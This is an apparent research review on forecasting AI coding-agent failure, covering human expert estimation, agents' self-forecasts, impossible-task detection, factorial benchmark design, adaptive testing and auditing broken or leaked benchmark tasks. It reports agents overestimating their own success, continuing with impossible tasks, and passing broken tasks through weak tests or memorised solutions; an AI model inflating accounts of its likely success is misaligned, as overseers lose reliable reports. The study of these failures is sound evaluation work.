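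Fixed scales solve part of the problem, since a question's ratings stay the same when new models appear. But models can exceed the range of difficulty that the questions cover. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's analysis of 21 models, found that at least one model had passed level 5 on every scale. No question in the collection has a rating above 5, so scores above that level are extrapolations. A predictor also has few failures to learn from when a model can answer most of the hardest questions. Zhou and colleagues gave the shortage of very hard questions as one reason their predictions were weaker on unseen material.

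The closest thing to evidence that predictors stay stable over time is METR's finding that the gap in success between messy and tidy tasks hardly changed from 2023 to 2025. But this finding covers only one set of tasks, and messiness combines 16 factors into one score, so the effects of individual factors could have changed while the overall gap stayed about the same.

Krsteski and Meyer's data would allow a direct test of how much worse a predictor gets after a year or two of progress in agents. Someone could fit the difficulties and weights using only agents released before 2025, score the predictions against the results of 2026 agents on held-out tasks, and compare those scores with the scores from weights fitted to the 2026 agents.

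## Predictions by human experts and by the agents themselves

A forecaster can ask someone who knows the work for a prediction instead of rating the task's features and fitting weights to them. Most software organisations rely on expert judgement to estimate effort. *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) cites a survey at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which 83% of estimators relied mainly on informal comparisons with past jobs and 7% on formal models.

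In most fields, relying on experts' predictions instead of statistical formulas would be a poor choice, but software has been an exception. The psychologist Meehl began comparing the two methods in the 1950s. By 1986 he could cite nearly 90 studies, on subjects from football results to liver disease, and hardly half a dozen favoured the experts even slightly.

### Experts against formulas in software

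Jørgensen found fifteen studies that compared experts' estimates with those from formulas such as COCOMO and function points. Experts did better in five, formulas did better in five, and the other five found no difference. The result depended heavily on how researchers set up the comparison.

| Kind of study | Experts better | No difference | Formulas better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments with uncalibrated formulas | 4 | 0 | 0 |
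| Experiments with calibrated formulas | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Field studies and surveys | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Two others | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row compares experts with formulas that nobody had fitted to the organisation, a fault that also made COCOMO's estimates poor in Kemerer's test. Calibrated formulas did better, but three of the four experiments that used them tested students, who had little experience. In the field, people may often have adjusted the formula's answer before using it, so some of the formulas' wins may be due to a combination of formula and judgement.

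*Forecasting of Software Development Work Effort* (Jørgensen, 2007) compared the average expert with the average formula in sixteen studies. Experts were more accurate in ten and formulas in six. The six field studies were split evenly. Twelve studies reported relative errors, which averaged 99% for experts and 107% for formulas when weighted by the number of estimates. The best formula was more accurate than the average expert in seven of the eight studies that allowed the comparison, but a firm has to choose its formula before it knows which is best. Four studies combined expert estimates with formulas, and the combinations were about as accurate as the best single method.

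### Local knowledge and optimism

Experts can use facts that no formula includes. In Jørgensen and Boehm's published debate, *Software Development Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen gives the example of a serious conflict between a project leader and the best programmer. Such knowledge can't fully explain the experts' record, though. In four of the sixteen studies, the experts had the same information as the formulas, and they were still more accurate in three of those four.

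The argument for formulas is that experts are easily swayed. In one experiment that Jørgensen describes, an early estimate based on little information strongly influenced people's later estimates, even though the researchers had told them not to use it. People are also too optimistic about their own work. One group of psychologists found that the only remedy that worked was having someone else make the prediction. People estimating their own job tend to imagine the steps, while an outsider is more likely to recall how long similar jobs took.

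Boehm argues in the debate that pressure from a customer or manager doesn't lower a formula's estimate. Anyone who wants a lower estimate has to change the size or a rating, and that change is recorded. Jørgensen replies that sizes and ratings are judgements too, so pressure can still affect the estimate through them.

One of the fifteen studies examined something close to failure prediction. Researchers interviewed 54 software maintainers before and after a maintenance task to find out how well they could foresee unexpected problems. A simple regression based only on whether the task was small or large predicted the problems better than maintainers with long experience did.

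### Human labels on agent tasks

People usually express the difficulty of an agent task as the time a person would need to do it. On METR's tasks, which vary enormously in length, human times accounted for about 80% of the variation in agents' average success. The time labels that developers gave to SWE-bench Verified tasks are much coarser. There are only four, and 91% of the tasks have one of the lowest two, so about 43% of all pairs of tasks have the same label. The twelve small fixes that every agent failed were all labelled as taking an hour or less.

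Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, compared these labels with the number of tokens agents used. They ran eight models in the OpenHands scaffold, four times on each of the 500 tasks. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.32. After allowing for ties, this means the task with the longer label used more tokens in about 71% of pairs with different labels. About 11% of the tasks labelled over an hour used fewer tokens than the average task labelled under 15 minutes. Tasks that used more tokens had lower success rates, so the labels are probably somewhat predictive of success too.

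### Asking the agent

Agents' forecasts of their own success tend to be optimistic, as people's are. Anthropic's *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes models trained to predict which questions they could answer. They did this well and kept some of the ability on new kinds of task, but their probabilities were less reliable there. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (Ezra, Weizman and Azaria, 2025) reports that models were generally poor at predicting features of their own answers, including whether a question would be hard for them, and that larger models were not consistently better.

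Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. The researchers turned off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't use it to solve a task before forecasting. Every model overestimated its success rate, although the researchers warned in the prompt that a wrong forecast could lead to a serious mistake. Most models still did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. The Claude models were the only ones whose forecasts tended to improve with capability.

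In their test on SWE-bench Pro, Kaddour and colleagues also collected forecasts before any attempt. The forecaster was an agent built on the same model as the agent that would do the task. It read the repository, without running or changing any code, and estimated the chance of success. In a separate test, another agent built on that model reviewed the finished solution.

| Model | Actual success rate | AUC before the attempt | AUC after seeing the solution |
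|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

These figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 tasks. The 95% interval for Claude's forecasts before the attempt runs from 0.49 to 0.78, so those forecasts may be no better than guessing. The evidence of optimism is much clearer, with Gemini's forecasts before the attempt averaging 99%. Agreement between models did not make predictions reliable. All three predicted the same outcome for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

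Seeing the solution didn't make the forecasts more accurate, perhaps because a plausible solution is reassuring. For one change to a web browser, the forecast before the attempt was a 45% chance of success, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an internal setting. The reviewing agent gave the finished solution an 82% chance, but it failed.

Forecasts don't reliably improve as the agent works, either. Barkan and colleagues asked ten models for a new forecast after every tool call on SWE-bench Verified. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better at the end than after the first call. Models that reasoned before answering did no better than the others.

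### The cost of overconfidence

An agent can rank tasks perfectly and still accept tasks it can't do. Suppose it predicts a 95% chance of success on every task it can do and an 80% chance on every task it can't. Its AUC is 1, but if it accepts every task it gives more than a 50% chance, it will accept them all.

Barkan and colleagues tested such choices by offering models nine coding contracts in a row. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one cost $1. Each contract had a 50% chance of being one the model could complete, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. The models saw the result of each contract they accepted before deciding on the next.

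GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts. Its profits rose although it had become no better at telling the tasks apart, because declining more contracts made use of the ability it already had. The models' decisions mostly fitted their stated forecasts, so their bad choices came mainly from overconfident forecasts. Real work would be harder to sort, because the researchers chose tasks that the original models had either all solved or all failed.

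### Training an agent to forecast

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step the chance that its current run would succeed. The main reward for each forecast was 1 minus its Brier score, which is highest on average when the model states the true chance. If that chance is 0.3, the reward averages 0.79 for a forecast of 0.3 and 0.43 for a forecast of 0.9.

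In a text-based simulation of household tasks, training reduced the average gap between stated and observed success rates from 0.42 to less than 0.12. Training also raised the AUC of early forecasts by 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the form of the reward. The trained agent could predict from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was much worse at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones, a weakness that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found in monitors.

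Training on recorded runs gave AUCs of 0.68 to 0.85 in three simulated environments. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output scored 0.79 to 0.86, so much of the accuracy of these forecasts may come from how far the run had progressed.

### Recognising impossible tasks

A missing tool should be easier to notice than a difficult bug, because the agent can compare the request with its list of tools. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, tested this with 1,036 tasks that they had tried to make impossible. They ran three models on solvable tasks, found the tools that all the successful runs had used, and removed them. For example, they might remove the payment tool from a task that required a payment. People checked 283 of the altered tasks and confirmed that over 94% were impossible.

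The researchers then told nine models to judge each task before starting and to reply with a stop signal if the necessary tools were missing. The table shows five of the nine.

| Model | Success on the original tasks | Impossible tasks it continued with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.1% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 59.0% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
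| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |

Even DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the highest success rate of the nine, continued with more than half of the impossible tasks. On simulated customer-service tasks, where the agent has to keep track of a longer exchange, DeepSeek-V4-Flash continued 99.1% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues report that splitting the work between a planner and an executor cut the average rate from 54.6% to 17.5%. However, 54.6% matches DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate, while the nine models average about 49%. An agent that refused every task would score 0%, so a useful agent must have a low rate and also start the tasks it can do.

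### Predicting token use

Predicting how many tokens an agent will use is the closest counterpart to estimating a project's effort. Bai and colleagues had each agent inspect the repository and estimate its own token use stage by stage, without attempting the fix. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. That accounts for about 15% of the variation.

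Every model underestimated how much text it would process. The error was greatest for the text it reads, which accumulates because the scaffold resends the whole history at each step. People also underestimate software projects, which take 30 to 40% more effort than planned on average, according to Jørgensen.

Chance also limits how accurate these forecasts can be. For the same agent and task, the most expensive of four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. The forecasts can also be expensive. GPT-5.2's forecasts cost less than 6% as much as doing the task, but those of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 4 cost more than twice as much. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes an alternative to the agent's own estimate of token use, a cheap probe that predicts the cost of a new coding task.

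### Consistency of ratings

Most formulas depend partly on judgement, because they need ratings from an estimator or a judge model as inputs. Jørgensen cites two reasons why formulas beat experts in other fields. Formulas always give the same answer to the same inputs, and they weight each input by how well it predicts the outcome. A formula that uses ratings still weights its inputs well, but its answers for the same task will vary if the ratings do.

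One person's estimates of the same task can vary a great deal. In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen had seven experienced professionals estimate sixty programming tasks over three months, with six of the tasks appearing twice. The higher of a person's two estimates exceeded the lower by 71% on average, and one person estimated 80 hours for a task and later 30 hours for the same task. The correlation between first and second estimates was 0.7.

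Random variation of this kind limits how well a rating can predict anything. If two ratings of the same tasks correlate at r, a single rating can't be expected to correlate with the outcome above √r, which is 0.84 when r is 0.7. Averaging k independent ratings helps:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.7, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 2.1/2.4, or about 0.88, which raises the limit to 0.94. Averaging doesn't remove an error that the ratings share. In Grimstad and Jørgensen's study, the most consistent person's repeated estimates differed by a median of 11%, but that person's estimates had a median error of 81% in an earlier experiment on the same software.

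The evidence on judge models is less direct. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with a human consensus, while Ge and colleagues' predictor became much less accurate on one benchmark when they changed the judge. Neither result shows whether a judge would give a task the same rating twice. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the ratings in separate sessions and vary the wording and order of the scales. Fixing the model's settings to make its output repeatable would not be a substitute, because that would hide how much a rating depends on the wording of the question.

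## Using difficulty features to design agent evaluations

A designer could plan an agent evaluation with the method that cost models use for software projects. The designer would rate the features of each draft task, apply weights from past results, and know roughly which agents would fail before paying for any runs. This assumes that someone can rate the features before an agent attempts the task, that weights from past results hold for new tasks and different agents, and that the recorded outcomes are correct. These assumptions held only partly for software projects, and they hold less well for agents.

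### Where the comparison with cost models breaks down

The most informative features are often the hardest to get in advance. The three that most influenced Al-Haque and Johnson's predictions all describe the reference solution, which a live bug doesn't have yet. Labels available earlier may not help much. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) audited 734 command-line agent tasks and found that the difficulty labels language models attach to tasks while generating them barely track how often agents pass.

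Weights also lose accuracy on unfamiliar work, as Krsteski and Meyer found on new benchmarks and some firms found when they borrowed cost models.

The solver changes much faster in agent evaluation than it did in software estimation. COCOMO's 1981 weights lasted until the 1990s, but OpenAI reports that the success rate of leading models on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In item response theory, an increase in the chance of success on a task from 23% to 80% corresponds to a gain of 2.6 units of ability.

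A new ability estimate can account for that change if the same tasks stay hard. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents that used different models in the same scaffold, and most pairs had the same outcome on only 60 to 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Part of this disagreement comes from differences in strength. If one agent solves 75% of the tasks and another solves 50%, their outcomes must differ on at least a quarter of the tasks, even if the same tasks are hard for both. The list of failures therefore changes from model to model, but we can't tell from these figures how much the feature weights change.

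Recorded outcomes can understate or overstate an agent's ability. If about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken, as OpenAI estimates, an agent that solved every sound task and no broken one would score about 70%. A score of 80.3% means models also pass some of the broken tasks, perhaps because weak tests accept incomplete fixes. If a predictor is fitted to such results, its predictions will reflect faults in the tasks as well as their difficulty.

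Each agent run also gives less information than a completed project gives a cost modeller. If a project estimated at 465 person-months takes 600, the modeller learns that the estimate was 135 person-months too low. An agent run usually gives only a pass or a fail, and even after ten runs with five passes, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 24% to 76%.

Evaluators have one advantage over firms. They can give an agent the same task a hundred times, or change one detail and try again, without the agent remembering earlier attempts. A firm's team would remember the first time it built a system.

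### Refitting, baselines and recorded forecasts

Calibration improved cost models more than any change to their formulas did. For agents, calibration means fitting the predictor to an organisation's own tasks and refitting it for each generation of models. When a new model arrives, an evaluator can run it on a fixed set of past tasks that covers the range of each feature. If the model improves on some kinds of task but not others, the evaluator needs to refit the predictor's feature weights as well as re-estimate the model's ability.

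*Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a paper on choosing which tests to run, includes a method with no fitted weights. A judge model scores each task on several factors, each on a four-point scale. The method then standardises the scores within the benchmark and adds them with equal weight. The weights don't need refitting, but a factor can still stop predicting difficulty.

A new feature is worth rating only if it improves on a forecast based on length alone. Huang and colleagues made this kind of comparison using two measures, work and depth. Work is the number of lines in the reference solution. Depth is the smallest turn limit under which one of two models passes when the agent knows the limit. A chain of twenty steps has a depth of one if the agent can write them all in a single script. Of the machine-generated tasks that their main test model could solve, 94% were solved within three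 turns.

Depth predicted difficulty beyond what work predicted, while the number of turns an agent took without a limit did not. This is better evidence for depth than most benchmarks provide, but measuring depth this way requires running agents on the tasks, and the measure may partly reflect difficulty itself. An agent that passes a task half the time could by chance fail under a limit of three turns and pass under a limit of five, and the task would then count as deeper.

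For tasks with separate stages, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a stricter baseline. The evaluator measures the agent on each stage as a short task of its own, predicts success on the whole task from those results, and calculates

horizon residual = ln(predicted success / actual success)

If an agent passes each of ten stages 95% of the time, its predicted success rate on the whole task is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If its actual rate is 40%, the residual, which is the natural log of the predicted rate divided by the actual rate, is 0.4. The residual would be zero if the longer task only added more chances to fail. A positive residual means that something else also makes the task harder, but it doesn't identify the cause.

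Peng and colleagues want evaluators to specify the stages, starting points and budgets in advance. Otherwise, someone could divide a task in several ways and report only the division with the largest residual. The same precaution suits any forecast of failure. Before the first run, the evaluator would record the model version, scaffold, budget, probability for each task, scoring rule and baseline. This would prevent anyone from quietly dropping features that failed to predict anything.

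### Results by difficulty band

An overall success rate depends on the mix of easy and hard tasks. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports results separately for easy, medium and hard tasks. Its 134 tasks are jobs for a personal assistant, such as dealing with a disrupted trip. The numbers below are the shares of tasks that each of three models passed in all three runs.

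| Model | All 134 tasks | 69 easy | 46 medium | 19 hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53.7% | 79.7% | 34.8% | 5.3% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 51.5% | 85.5% | 21.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 49.3% | 82.6% | 19.6% | 0% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi look almost equal overall, but Kimi reliably passed four more easy tasks, while GPT-5.5 reliably passed six more medium tasks and one more hard task. Differences this small could be due to chance. If they are real, a firm whose work is 20% easy, 50% medium and 30% hard could expect reliable success on about 35% of its tasks with GPT-5.5 and 28% with Kimi.

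For that calculation, the firm has to sort its own tasks into the same bands. It can't do this before running the tasks if it uses Long and colleagues' method, which sets the bands from the average score of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, over three runs. The bands are also a poor way to judge DeepSeek-V4-Pro itself, because the hard tasks are by definition the ones it did badly on.

Bands based on ratings avoid both problems. *FIRE-Bench* scores each of its research tasks from 1 to 3 on three scales. One covers how far the problem branches into sub-questions, another covers how easily a naive analysis would mislead, and the third includes how much the agent must combine results across conditions. Totals of 3 or 4 count as easy, 5 or 6 as medium, and 7 to 9 as hard. Huang and colleagues found that difficulty labels assigned in advance can be nearly useless, so a designer would still need to check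 that agents succeed less often in each harder band.

Long and colleagues' task ratings might help in designing agent evaluations. They rated each task on six yes-or-no factors, including whether it spans several services and whether the starting data contain errors. For the strongest models, the combination of factors accounted for 18.6% of the variation between tasks, compared with 9.6% for the task's subject area. Some of that advantage may arise because the six factors can sort tasks into 64 groups, while there are only ten subject areas. Comparing the factors with task length would be a harder test.

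### Building versions of one task

Ge and colleagues can't tell whether the features in their predictor cause difficulty or are only correlated with it. They suggest building tasks that differ in a single aspect. A factorial design does this for several features at once by including every combination. Two levels each of novelty, depth and dependency give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of a task.

Suppose the base task is to write eight functions for a program that prepares sales reports.

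| Feature | Low level | High level |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | the program uses a popular public library | the same library has new names and different conventions |
| Depth | the agent can write the functions in any order | each function needs a value that appears only when the previous one runs |
| Dependency | 28 requirements, each about one function | 28 requirements, one for each pair of functions |

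All eight versions have the same number of functions and requirements, but they may differ in length, meaning human completion time, because requirements that link functions will probably slow people down. The designer would have to time people on every version and simplify some functions until the times match. Hiring people who know neither form of the library would help, since the new names would then add little to their completion times. The designer could also run the deep versions under Huang and colleagues' turn limits to check that an agent can't finish them in one script.

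Here are some invented success rates.

| Version | Familiar library | Altered library |
|---|---|---|
| Any order, separate requirements | 80% | 75% |
| Fixed order, separate requirements | 75% | 70% |
| Any order, linked requirements | 70% | 45% |
| Fixed order, linked requirements | 65% | 40% |

The average success rate is 72.5% with the familiar library and 57.5% with the altered one, so novelty lowers success by 15 points overall. The drop is 5 points when the requirements are separate and 25 when they are linked, a 20-point difference that statisticians call an interaction. Someone who changed only the library, starting from the simplest version, would see a 5-point drop and might conclude that novelty hardly matters.

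### How many runs the design needs

For one base task, the total number of runs is roughly

N = 7.84 × 4p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the average success rate and d is the smallest effect worth detecting. The constant 7.84 gives a real effect of that size an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.10, N is 784, or 98 runs of each version. Every run counts towards the estimates for all three features, so three separate experiments of the same precision would need three times as many runs in total. Detecting a 10-point interaction takes four times as many, or 3,136.

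Those runs would describe only one task, about sales reports. To generalize to other tasks, the designer needs many base tasks, each in eight versions. The number depends on how much a feature's effect varies between base tasks. If the standard deviation of that effect is 20 points, which is a guess, detecting an average effect of 10 points requires the following:

| Runs of each version | Base tasks | Versions to build | Total runs |
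|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 | 1,040 | 1,040 |
| 2 | 81 | 648 | 1,296 |
| 5 | 51 | 408 | 2,040 |
| 10 | 42 | 336 | 3,360 |

Running the agents is likely to cost less than writing the task versions and timing people on them. Ge and colleagues put the cost of running 500 SWE-bench tasks at $350 to $500. At that rate, 3,360 runs would cost less than $3,400, though longer tasks would cost more. Timing one person for an hour on each version would take 336 to 1,040 hours, and someone has to write the versions first. So running each version five or ten times is probably better value than building more tasks.

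*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reports a smaller experiment, which varied the background information given to two agents on 17 real coding tasks. Its 288 usable runs showed only that any effect on success was probably smaller than 10 to 15 points. The paper calculates that properly ruling out a 10-point effect would take about 120 tasks.

The study also found that the two agents had different borderline tasks, meaning tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails. In a factorial design, a base task that an agent always passes or always fails in all eight versions provides no information about the features. Only 17.7% of Al-Haque and Johnson's tasks had mixed results for their agent. Designers would have to adjust the base tasks to suit the agent under test, and perhaps again for its successor.

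### Experiments that come close

No published benchmark appears to have crossed novelty, depth and dependency at a fixed length. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (Anand, Wang and Du, 2026) comes closest, keeping the amount of work constant at eight operations per task. For each operation, the agent must choose the right option using numbers that change as it works. The paper varies the length of the longest chain of operations, the number of options, how many numbers the agent has to track, and whether the feedback repeats the current values of those numbers.

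The tests mainly used simple programs with known weaknesses, to see whether the design would detect those weaknesses. A program that could remember only two numbers passed every task when the feedback repeated the values, but only about 1.2% when it had to track eight numbers without that help. Another program checked the options one at a time, up to a limit, and failed when there were too many. A program that built an index of the options did not fail this way. So a feature's effect can depend entirely on how the solver works.

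The study also found that making a task deeper without adding work gives the agent less freedom to choose what to do next, so depth is not the only thing that changes. Eight independent operations can be done in 40,320 orders, while a single chain of eight can be done in only one. This freedom can also differ between tasks of equal depth. A program that picked its order at random had a 1 in 16 chance of finishing one kind of depth-two task and a 1 in 70 chance of finishing another.

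The results from language models are too limited to use. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, completed none of 256 tasks. GPT-6 Luna completed 8 of 16 in an experiment that used half of the possible feature combinations. Its success rate was 25 percentage points lower on deep tasks, but the standard error was also about 25 points. Its success rate was 50 points higher with eight options than with two, which is hard to believe and could be chance. Testing half the combinations requires fewer runs but mixes each feature's effect with interactions among the other three features.

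*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger factorial experiment on models without tools. It varied the complexity of logic puzzles, their length in statements and the share of statements that were relevant, giving each open model 100 puzzles at each of 140 settings. Length had the strongest effect. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% with 20 statements to 40% with 50, while GPT-5's fell only from 100% to 98%. The 32,000-token limit on puzzle and answer combined may have lowered accuracy further on the longest puzzles. The experiment shows that a full factorial design is practical when a computer can generate the tasks, but it varied length instead of holding it constant.

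Other studies have used parts of this design. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extended base tasks by adding intermediate steps or combining several tasks, and collected more than 3,100 runs. Its deeper tasks are also longer, so the results can't separate the effect of depth from that of length. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) ran each of five coding tasks ten times under every condition, and its analysis allowed for differences between tasks. However, the conditions varied features of the instruction file rather than the task, and five tasks are a small sample to generalise from.

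*HEPTABench* (2026) suggests a way to vary how much a task requires a new idea. Its physics tasks can be given with more or less help, such as a formula, while the goal and scoring rules stay the same. A designer could withhold the central idea in one version of a task and supply it in another, though the hint would also let people finish faster.

### Adaptive testing

An evaluator who already has difficulty estimates can use them to choose which tasks to run. In adaptive testing, a method from school exams, each result affects which task comes next. The most useful task is one that the agent has an even chance of passing, since the result is then hardest to foresee. In the simple item response model, a task's information about ability is

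information = p(1 − p)

where p is the predicted chance of success. Suppose the current estimate of an agent's ability is 1.

| Task difficulty | Predicted success | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.10 |

The evaluator runs the task with difficulty 1, which gives about five times as much information as the easiest task would. If the agent passes, its estimated ability rises and the next task is harder, and if it fails, the next task is easier.

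Ge and colleagues tried this on SWE-bench Verified with 30 pairings of model and scaffold that they had left out of the fitting. Their initial estimate of each agent's ability was the sum of its model's and scaffold's abilities, estimated from other pairings. Before the agents attempted any tasks, the average error in these estimates was 0.79. Choosing tasks at random, with almost no starting information about the agent, took about ten tasks to reach the same accuracy. By about 40 tasks, the methods were equally accurate.

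The starting estimate therefore saves about ten runs, worth $7 to $10 at the benchmark's average cost per run. This saving would matter more if each run took a day or needed an expert to grade it. Stopping after 40 tasks instead of running all 500 saves more, and this can also be done with randomly selected tasks.

Adaptive testing saves less with a newly released model, because there are no earlier results on which to base a starting estimate. It also assumes that the task difficulties, which Ge and colleagues took from other agents' results on the same benchmark, still hold for the new agent. If the new agent finds different tasks hard, or remembers some of the answers, a short test could give a precise but wrong estimate of its ability. Running a few randomly chosen tasks alongside the adaptive ones would help to reveal this.

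### Auditing surprising results

A prediction can also be useful when it turns out to be wrong. If agents find a task much harder than its features suggest, the task may be broken. If they find it much easier, the solution may have leaked into their training data. In a residual audit, an evaluator calculates

residual = observed difficulty − predicted difficulty

and examines the tasks with the largest positive and negative values. Krsteski and Meyer illustrate this with the two Django tasks from SWE-bench Verified, measuring difficulty in standard deviations from the benchmark's average.

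| Task | Observed | Predicted | Residual | Known problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django 14725 | +1.46 | +0.05 | +1.41 | hidden tests require an unstated name |
| Django 11451 | −0.51 | +0.05 | −0.56 | GPT-5.2 can produce the fix from memory |

Both residuals are in the expected direction, but two cases chosen for their known faults can't validate the method. The predictor also gave both tasks the same difficulty, so ranking them by residual gives the same order as ranking them by success rate.

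The residual for Django 11451 isn't unusual. A predictor that correlates with difficulty at about 0.4 leaves residuals with a standard deviation of about 0.92. If they follow a bell curve, about 135 of 500 tasks would have a residual of −0.56 or lower, and about 30 would have a residual of +1.41 or higher. An auditor could read 30 tasks, but 135 is a lot to investigate for one known leak.

Django 14725 also has both kinds of fault. OpenAI uses it as an example of leaked information, because GPT-5.2 recalled from Django's release notes that the parameter `edit_only` was added in version 4.1. The task doesn't give the parameter's name, which is unfair to agents that don't know it and gives an advantage to any that remember it. Averaging over all agents hides this, but calculating residuals for each agent might reveal it, since a few agents would pass a task that most others fail.

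OpenAI chose which SWE-bench Verified tasks to audit based on failures instead of residuals. At least six engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, and another team checked any problem they reported.

| Finding | Share of the 138 tasks |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description leaves out | 18.8% |
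| Other serious faults | 5.1% |
| No serious fault found | 40.6% |

In one task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation` that the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In a task from SymPy, a mathematics library, the tests cover all three bugs fixed by the original change, but the description mentions only one. Agents often fixed that bug and still failed.

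The audit shows that frequent failure is a good reason to inspect a task. It doesn't show how much better inspecting these tasks is than inspecting tasks at random, because OpenAI did not review the tasks that o3 solved consistently. Its later audit of SWE-Bench Pro has a similar gap, because engineers reviewed only the 286 of 731 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. They judged 249 of those to be broken.

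Unexpected successes can also be a sign that tasks have leaked into training data. OpenAI first suspected this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its researchers had considered almost impossible. They then tested for leaks directly by giving GPT-5 up to 15 turns to elicit memorized details of each task from three other models. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions that could only have come from training. Evaluators need to run such tests because an unexpected success may instead mean that the predictor missed a feature that made the task easy.

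In Mehtiyev and Assunção's study, all 19 agents failed twelve tasks that needed only a small fix. On most of these tasks, the agents seem to have judged poorly where to make the change. Removing every task with a large positive residual would remove tasks like these and raise the agents' scores. An auditor should remove a task only for a fault that reviewers can identify without knowing how agents performed on it.

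A proper test of residual audits would be fairly small. Reviewers would examine the tasks with the largest positive residuals, mixed with randomly chosen tasks, without knowing which were which. If 60% of the first group and 30% of the second were broken, about 40 tasks in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A third group, made up of the tasks with the lowest success rates, would show whether the predictor finds faults that a simple list of failures would miss.
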